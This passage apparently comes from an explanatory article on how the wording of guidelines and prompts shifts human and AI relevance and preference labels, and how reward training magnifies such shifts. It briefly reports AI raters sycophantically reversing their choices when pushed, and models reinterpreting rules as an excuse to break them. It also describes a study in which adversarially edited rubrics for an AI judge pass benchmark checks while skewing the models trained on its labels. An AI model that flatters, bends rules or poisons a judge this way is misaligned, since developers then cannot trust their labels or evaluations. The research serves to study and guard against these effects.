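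| Agreement between | Short statement | Detailed guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The two assessors | 0.519 | 0.528 |
| First assessor and the official judgments | 0.454 | 0.555 |
| Second assessor and the official judgments | 0.710 | 0.637 |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. The official judgments included the senior lawyer's corrections, so the test favored the guidelines that lawyer had written. In the wheelchair-access experiment, where the answer key also came from one set of instructions, those instructions raised accuracy by 11 points.

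Webber suggests that people may be unable to put their idea of relevance into writing, or that readers can't keep so many instructions in mind. The assessors were final-year high school students, apparently the paper's two co-authors. If they knew the researchers expected the guidelines to help, that knowledge didn't produce the expected result.

The experiment can rule out only a large improvement. The researchers planned for enough documents to detect a rise of 0.23 in kappa. With about 234 documents per condition, the margin of error for the difference between 0.519 and 0.528 is roughly 0.15, so the guidelines could have raised agreement between these two people by as much as 0.16 or lowered it by nearly that much.

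That margin accounts only for the choice of documents. Adding more documents would measure the same two students more precisely, but it would not improve the estimate of how other assessors would respond. With the guidelines, one student moved 0.10 closer to the official judgments and the other moved 0.07 further away. The average change is 0.01. If the two students are treated as a sample of assessors in general, its margin of error is about 1.1, which is larger than the distance between chance agreement and perfect agreement. The experiment also covered only one topic.

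Other researchers, including Kinney and colleagues and Al-Harbi and Smucker, have found that instructions have some effect on assessors. Discussion may help more than longer written instructions. In the same experiment, the two students later went through the documents together. On the documents from the short-statement condition, one student's agreement with the official judgments rose from 0.454 to 0.677, but the other's hardly changed, so the first may just have deferred to the second. Webber also cites a 2002 project by Sormunen in which six master's students met regularly over six months and reached a kappa of 0.69 with TREC's original judgments. TREC's own assessors had agreed with one another at only 0.45 to 0.51 in an earlier comparison.

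### Documents seen earlier

An assessor's cut-off for relevance can move even when the instructions don't change. *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) examined how the documents at the start of a session affect judgments of later ones. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in that study, assessors who began with poor documents graded later ones higher than assessors who began with good documents did.

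The shift went the other way in the shopping task described earlier, where workers whose practice items were mostly matches became more willing to accept products. This may be because the practice items came with correct answers, which taught workers how often to expect a match. Documents without answers only give assessors something to compare the next one with, so a mediocre page looks good after four useless ones.

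*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes a test for the same effect in language models. The model grades a batch that opens with either irrelevant or highly relevant documents and ends with the same set of moderately relevant ones. Any difference in the grades for that shared set must come from the documents before it. Models show the effect, and Chen and colleagues tried to reduce it by telling three older models to imitate a personality. Imitating a highly agreeable person reduced the effect in all eight test setups for both Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison didn't check whether the grades became more accurate. Two simpler options are to shuffle the documents for each assessor, which spreads the effect across documents, or to have a model judge one document at a time.

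### Why rankings survive disagreement

Voorhees (1998) tested whether this disagreement affects how systems rank, working at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs TREC. Three assessors judged documents for each topic, and choosing one of the three for each topic gives a very large number of possible answer keys. The rankings of systems from different keys were very similar.

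Researchers usually measure this similarity with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings have a tau of −1. Webber reports a tau of 0.94 for Voorhees's study, and Parry and colleagues report 0.89. Even the lower figure means that about 94% of pairs of systems kept their order.

Parry and colleagues found much the same with modern systems. On a four-grade scale, their assessors' kappa with the original judgments was only 0.11 to 0.19, but tau was about 0.9. The exceptions were mostly systems that used large language models or had learned from them, and some of these dropped several places. The researchers suspect that, after years of testing on the same collection, developers had come to fit their systems to the original assessors' opinions.

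Rankings of search systems are stable because differences between individual assessors tend to cancel out. A strict assessor lowers every system's score on one topic, and a lenient assessor may raise them all on the next. The differences cancel out only if they are unrelated to which system found a document. Webber warns about assessors who just look for keywords, because they would favor systems that do the same.

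New instructions are riskier than new assessors in this respect, because they push every assessor in the same direction. In an invented example, three systems answer the query about ibuprofen and alcohol. System A favors pages that repeat the query's words, including many research papers. System C favors plain patient leaflets, and system B is in between. The table shows precision at ten under three criteria.

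| A document is relevant if it | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions ibuprofen and alcohol together | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| says whether the combination is safe | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| says so in words a patient could follow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The second criterion is stricter than the first and lowers every score, but the order stays the same, so tau is 1. The third criterion reverses the order, so tau is −1. Between the first criterion and the third, A loses six documents, B loses three and C loses one. Two systems change places when the leader's loss exceeds the other system's loss by more than the lead. A led C by three documents and lost five more than C did.

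Using more queries wouldn't fix this if A keeps returning research papers. The difference wouldn't be an error either, because the first criterion measures whether a document is on the topic, while the third is closer to measuring how useful it is to a patient. Voorhees's result shows that a collection can tolerate assessors who disagree about one definition, but not that the choice of definition is unimportant.

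### Language models as assessors

Researchers now often use a language model to judge relevance. The prompt replaces the guideline, and the model grades each document. Because one model applies one prompt to the whole collection, a phrase that makes the model more lenient affects every system's results, with no mix of assessors to offset the effect.

Keller and colleagues tested how much information about the searcher a model needs to judge relevance. Models given only the query marked many more documents relevant than models also given a description and a narrative, and they agreed less with one another. The extra text improved agreement with human judgments even when a language model had generated it from the query and it didn't closely resemble TREC's original text. In some versions, the model generating the text was also given documents that people had already judged, so the text could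 pass on information about the human labels. Still, these models seem to have gained more from detail than Webber's two students did, though the students already had a topic statement, so the detail they were given was of a different kind.

Small differences in how people phrase a prompt can matter too. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 people and 15 language models to write prompts from the same task description, and kept 12 sets from each group. When GPT-4o gave yes-or-no judgments, its average kappa with TREC's assessors was 0.43 for prompts written by models and 0.27 for prompts written by people. The standard deviation for the human-written prompts was about 0.31, so some of them must have produced judgments little better than chance, while others worked well. All the human writers had published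 research on search, so inexperience with the subject can't explain these results.

In the paper's table, kappa varied less across prompts for grades from 0 to 3 than for yes-or-no judgments in five of the six combinations of model and prompt source. This mostly contradicts the paper's conclusion that prompts matter most when models give grades. For the two smaller models, however, average kappa on grades was at most about 0.1, which leaves little room for it to vary.

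The answer scale can also shift the cut-off between relevant and irrelevant. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that four small models often rated passages higher than TREC's assessors did. The models overrated fewer passages when the researchers collapsed their grades into relevant and irrelevant than when the researchers asked them a yes-or-no question. This is probably because the graded scale has a "related" level for passages that are on topic but don't answer the query. With only two options, a model may call those passages relevant.

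Shifts in labels caused by wording don't always change the rankings. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 812 pairs of queries and Brazilian legal documents using two prompts with the same three grades. The first prompt requested only a score, and the second requested a short reason before the score. Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model, labeled 290 pairs irrelevant with the first prompt and 209 with the second, while GPT-5 mini went from 215 to 216. The averaged grades of four human experts marked 513 pairs as irrelevant. The models were far more lenient than the experts under either prompt, and the choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of prompt.

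Even so, the models' labels often produced nearly the same ranking of 15 search systems as the experts' labels, with a tau above 0.9 for nDCG and reciprocal rank. Precision and recall were less reliable. Both reduce the grades to relevant or irrelevant, which may make them more sensitive to a lenient assessor. Eight of the 15 systems were versions of one keyword-matching method, which limited the variety of the set.

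*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) compared two established prompts on five models. One was the best human-written prompt from Arabzadeh and Clarke's study. The other was UMBRELA, a public reconstruction of the prompt behind Microsoft Bing's relevance labels, which divides relevance into aspects such as trustworthiness and fit with the searcher's intent. Switching prompts changed a model's agreement with human labels by up to 0.15 on a chance-corrected scale.

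The switch sometimes affected system rankings more than the researchers say. They describe the difference as small, with correlations typically within 0.01 to 0.03 of each other. But for nDCG over the top ten documents, all five models correlated better with the human ranking when they used UMBRELA. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.73 with the first prompt and 0.83 with UMBRELA, and two other models differed by 0.06 or more. Over the top 50 documents, the gap was about 0.01 for every model except GPT-4o. The experiment also kept 256 human judgments per topic and used the models only for the remaining documents, which would have hidden part of any effect on rankings.

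*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports similar stability across a wider range of designs. One of its prompts has the model grade a passage separately for exactness, coverage, topicality and fit with the context. All 12 sets of AI judgments, from the simplest prompt to the most elaborate, ranked systems much as human judgments did, with a tau between 0.91 and 0.95. But all the designs were meant to reproduce the same TREC labels, so their differences are like those among the assessors in Voorhees's study, who disagreed about how to apply a shared definition. A prompt that asked whether a patient could follow the document might produce a very different ranking.

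A prompt that works with one model may also fail with the next. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the wording of UMBRELA fixed and changed only the model. GPT-4o mini gave the same grade as TREC's assessors for 55.8% of passages in the 2019 collection, but its successor, GPT-5 mini, did so for only 35.6%. With a second prompt, which had the model check whether each passage answered a list of questions, the same upgrade raised the figure from 39.0% to 45.1%. In a separate analysis of Google's Gemini models, an AI reviewer attributed about 14% of the newer versions' mistakes with UMBRELA to reading the criteria too strictly, such as rejecting a good passage because it lacked one minor detail. The researchers recommend rechecking a prompt against human judgments whenever the model changes.

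## How wording effects reach trained models

Preference labels behave much like search judgments when developers train models on them, and some shifts in the labels reach the models. The hate speech layouts had a modest effect on classifiers trained on the labels they produced, and question patterns copied from examples probably inflated a benchmark score. How much of a shift reaches a model depends on whether annotators share it and on how hard the developer then optimizes.

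### Random errors and shared shifts

In the wasps' nest example, 70 of 100 raters picked the detailed response A as more helpful, and 40 picked it as less harmful. With 100 helpfulness labels, the margin of error around 70% is about 9 percentage points. With 10,000 labels from different raters, it is about 0.9 points, because chance differences between raters average out.

Random mistakes average out only partly. Suppose a fifth of the raters click the wrong button. The share picking A becomes

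0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

and collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to 62%, not to 70%. The score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49. But A still ranks above B, and it will as long as fewer than half of the raters misclick. A developer who knows the error rate can even recover the original share, since (0.62 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.70.

More data does not correct a shift that all raters share. If a developer wants to know which response is more helpful but the wording leads raters to judge harm instead, 10,000 labels will give a precise estimate that 40% favor A, and B will rank above A.

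Developers can also mix the two questions without noticing, for instance by merging datasets that both call the winning response "chosen". If half of the labels come from each question, the share picking A is 55% and the score gap is ln(55/45) = 0.20. If a fraction w comes from the helpfulness question, A stays ahead when

70w + 40(1 − w) > 50, or w > 1/3

The ranking flips once fewer than a third of the labels are about helpfulness, even though no rater has changed their answer to either question.

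### How training magnifies a gap

In reinforcement learning, a number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model, which has the highest average score after the penalty, gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / β). Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

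The score gap between A and B is the logarithm of the raters' odds of preferring A, so training multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If raters prefer A 70% of the time and the starting model writes both equally often, the trained model writes A 70% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, its odds of writing A are the raters' odds raised to the tenth power.

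| Labels used for training | Raters picking A | Score gap | Odds of A multiplied by | How often the trained model writes A rather than B, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 | 99.98% |
| Helpfulness, with a fifth flipped at random | 62% | 0.49 | 130 | 99% |
| Half helpfulness, half harmlessness | 55% | 0.20 | 7 | 88% |
| Harmlessness | 40% | −0.41 | 0.02 | 2% |

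The random errors barely affect what the model writes here, but changing the question almost completely reverses it. Even when only 55% of the labels prefer one kind of response, the model learns to strongly favor that kind.

These figures assume that the reward model has learned each gap exactly, that nobody rescales its scores, and that training reaches the best possible model. Developers often stop training before that point. A reward model also learns from many pairs at once, so a shift on one pair matters little unless the wording favors a general trait, such as caution or length. The starting model limits the effect too. If it is 1,000 times as likely to write A as B, multiplying those odds by 0.02 still leaves A 20 times as likely.

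### Swapped choices and flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if their labels didn't match their choices. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a mismatch *choice blindness*. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. On four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

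Participants may still have had preferences. In about a third of the explanations, they described the response they had originally picked, so some may have remembered their choice but missed the swap or not bothered to report it. Only 21% justified the wrong response using details from it. The page also hid the other response, which made a swap harder to spot than it would be on a normal labeling screen. Still, asking raters to confirm or explain their choices is evidently a poor way to catch errors.

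Wu then flipped random labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, and trained two small reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, fell by 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. The average gap between the two responses' scores shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

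The arithmetic above predicts roughly this result. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The gaps shrink most for clear-cut pairs. If 95% of raters prefer A, flipping a fifth of the labels cuts the gap from 2.94 to 1.21, but A still scores higher.

When Wu flipped the labels on the closest pairs, the 30% with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Flipping 30% of labels at random reversed it on 20%. A change of wording probably also affects close pairs most, so it may do more harm than the random flips suggest, though Wu didn't vary any wording to test this.

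A wording effect could be even harder to detect than Wu's flips, because a developer's test labels usually come from the same question as the training labels, whereas Wu tested every model on the original, unflipped labels. In the wasps' nest example, a model trained on helpfulness ranks A first and a model trained on harmlessness ranks B first. The table shows how many test labels each would match.

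| Model trained on | Helpfulness test labels | Harmlessness test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 70% | 40% |
| Harmlessness | 30% | 60% |

The conflict appears only when each model is tested on the other question's labels. Someone who tested each model only on its own question's labels would see 70% and 60%, and might conclude that the harmlessness labels were a little noisier.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. When half of the training labels were flipped, the reward model's picks scored no better than random ones under a model trained on the original labels. Its own scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so rising reward scores are not evidence that the labels measured the right thing.

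### AI raters

Many developers now have a language model compare responses, with the guideline as its prompt. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early version of this method, the prompt contains a principle from a written list called a constitution.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI labels as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring a response and people's. Collecting more AI labels doesn't reduce this bias. If an AI rater is off by 5 percentage points for some type of response, the preference rate estimated from a million of its labels will be off by 5 points too, while an estimate from 400 independent human labels has a standard error of only about 2.5 points.

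*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 AI raters on 880 items under two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers also repeated identical prompts and subtracted each rater's disagreement with itself. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points for rating the coherence of summaries on a 1-to-5 scale, 5.7 for judging facts, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage.

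The loss for preferences is small. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, the researchers couldn't establish that it exceeded 2 points, their threshold for practical importance. The loss for coherence ratings was partly due to the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. Merging the scale into high and low ratings cut the loss to 7.4 points. These figures don't show whether the changed verdicts moved in a consistent direction, and so whether they would cancel out in training.

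Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much larger effects using five wordings and five AI models. Kappa was 0.89 when a model was given the same prompt repeatedly. Across wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the main results table and 0.24 in the text. Ten freelancers using the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80, so the researchers conclude that AI raters are much more sensitive to wording than people are. The comparison may be unfair, though, because the human figures were "normalized to 0–1". If that means converting from a scale that starts at −1, the freelancers' kappa was only 0.60. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which rewording human guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72.

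Some supposedly equivalent prompts also differ in meaning. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared a prompt that lists quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness with one for choosing the response that "better satisfies the user request". Bellibatlu and colleagues found that such changes reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. A short, correct answer may satisfy a user without being complete, so some of those reversals could be legitimate.

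AI raters also readily reverse their choices when challenged. Wu told 13 of them, in effect, that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91% of the time. If a developer's prompt includes its own opinion, the labels may simply repeat that opinion.

### Constitutions and the models trained on them

The wording of a constitution can matter at several stages, starting when people choose its principles. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people might endorse "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" at different rates. They call the two statements logically equivalent, which isn't quite right, since honesty might also require an AI to volunteer information.

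In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model choose between responses using each of 185 principles. The odds that its choices matched people's were 1.27 times as high under positive principles, such as choosing the most helpful response, as under negative ones, such as choosing the least aggressive. The paper describes this as 27% more likely, but that increase in odds would raise a match rate of 55% only to about 61%.

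The pattern reversed when the researchers trained models on a constitution and tested how well they followed each principle. Eight of the ten principles with the best results were negative, and eight of the ten with the worst were positive, though the worst of all was negative. The positive principles tended to be abstract ones about benefiting humanity, while many of the negative ones were narrow rules, such as not giving medical advice. The study didn't reword any principle from positive to negative, so it can't separate the effect of framing from that of content.

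Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models on three constitutions that had the same rules and differed only in the reasons for them. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America and prefer certain cheeses. One constitution gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from the pro-America rule. The trained models behaved similarly on tests of harm and honesty, but with only one character-training run per constitution, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The paper also cites *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them.

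*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a guideline's wording can affect a trained model. Edits to an AI rater's instructions passed the usual benchmark checks but reduced its accuracy on other data by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness, and models trained on its labels shifted as well. The researchers chose the edits to cause such a shift, so these figures show how large a drop benchmarks can miss and are not estimates of the effect of an ordinary revision.

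More detailed definitions don't guarantee that people and AI raters will apply them alike. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four annotators had a full constitution that listed piracy as a nonviolent crime, but apparently only one applied that label to a request for help downloading a copyrighted movie for free. An AI rater that follows the text more literally would produce different labels from the same guideline, and the developer would have to decide whether the text or the annotators' judgment better reflected what it wanted.

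### Missing guidelines

Someone who reuses a dataset can investigate a suspicious shift only if they know what the annotators read. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check 1,603 papers published at major computational linguistics venues from 2018 to 2025. Guidelines were available for 34.1% of the 2,667 annotation tasks described in these papers.

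That figure is rough. When two people checked a sample of papers for guidelines, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.33, and Gemini's agreement with the final human labels was 0.43. The true share may be lower than a third, because the researchers selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, and these may report it more carefully than others do. The researchers also told human checkers to count only working links, while Gemini's instructions allowed broken ones.

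Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model gave fewer details overall than papers that built a dataset, even though their conclusion about which model is better may depend on a single preference question. A checklist the field introduced in 2022 led to no clear jump in reporting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers using AI annotators report the exact model, prompt and settings, which would take little work because the prompt already exists as a file.

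### Checks that developers can run

The most useful check is a cross-test like the one in the wasps' nest table. Ding and colleagues' results suggest running it on the kind of requests the model will face, because agreement on a benchmark may not hold for those requests.

Developers also need a baseline from items repeated in the same wording. *JudgeSense* shows that a comparison with that baseline can mislead when an AI rater is inconsistent to begin with. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when asked twice in the same words and 79.2% when the researchers reworded the prompt, a loss of 20.6 points. When the researchers ran it through agent software that handled items in batches, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%, a loss of only 12.4 points, although the ratings were much less reliable.

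Randomly assigning several wordings during data collection can turn part of the shift that a single wording would cause across all labels into variation that averages out. In the *Prompt Lottery* study, averaging an AI's scores across five wordings, instead of using only the default wording, raised their correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset, from 0.47 to 0.55 on another and from 0.49 to 0.54 on a third. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging each item five times rather than from varying the wording. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the wordings share.

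The versions of the instructions should ask for the same thing. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) has each AI model judge every pair of responses under three sets of instructions and in both orders, which separates the effect of wording from a tendency to pick the first response. But one set changes the standard by making any material error a reason to reject a response. That set helps identify pairs whose result depends on the standard, but its labels shouldn't be pooled with the others until someone decides which standard applies.

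With human raters, a project needs about 170 independent answers per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point shift on a pair, or group of similar pairs, on which raters are evenly split. It needs about 1,600 for a 5-point shift. A small pilot can therefore reveal a badly misleading question but not a slight bias, which training may still magnify.

Recording the wording with each label costs almost nothing and makes a correction possible later. For example, if one wording seems to reward length, a developer could train the reward model with an extra term:

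score gap = r_A − r_B + b × (length of A − length of B)

Each wording gets its own value of b, so the model can treat differences in how much raters favored length as effects of the wording instead of response quality. The developer still has to decide which wording led raters to give length the right weight, because the labels show only that the weights differ. Published tests of this kind of correction for annotation wording are hard to find. Even without the correction, a developer who later finds that a question misled raters can remove the affected labels and retrain, if the dataset records which labels were affected.
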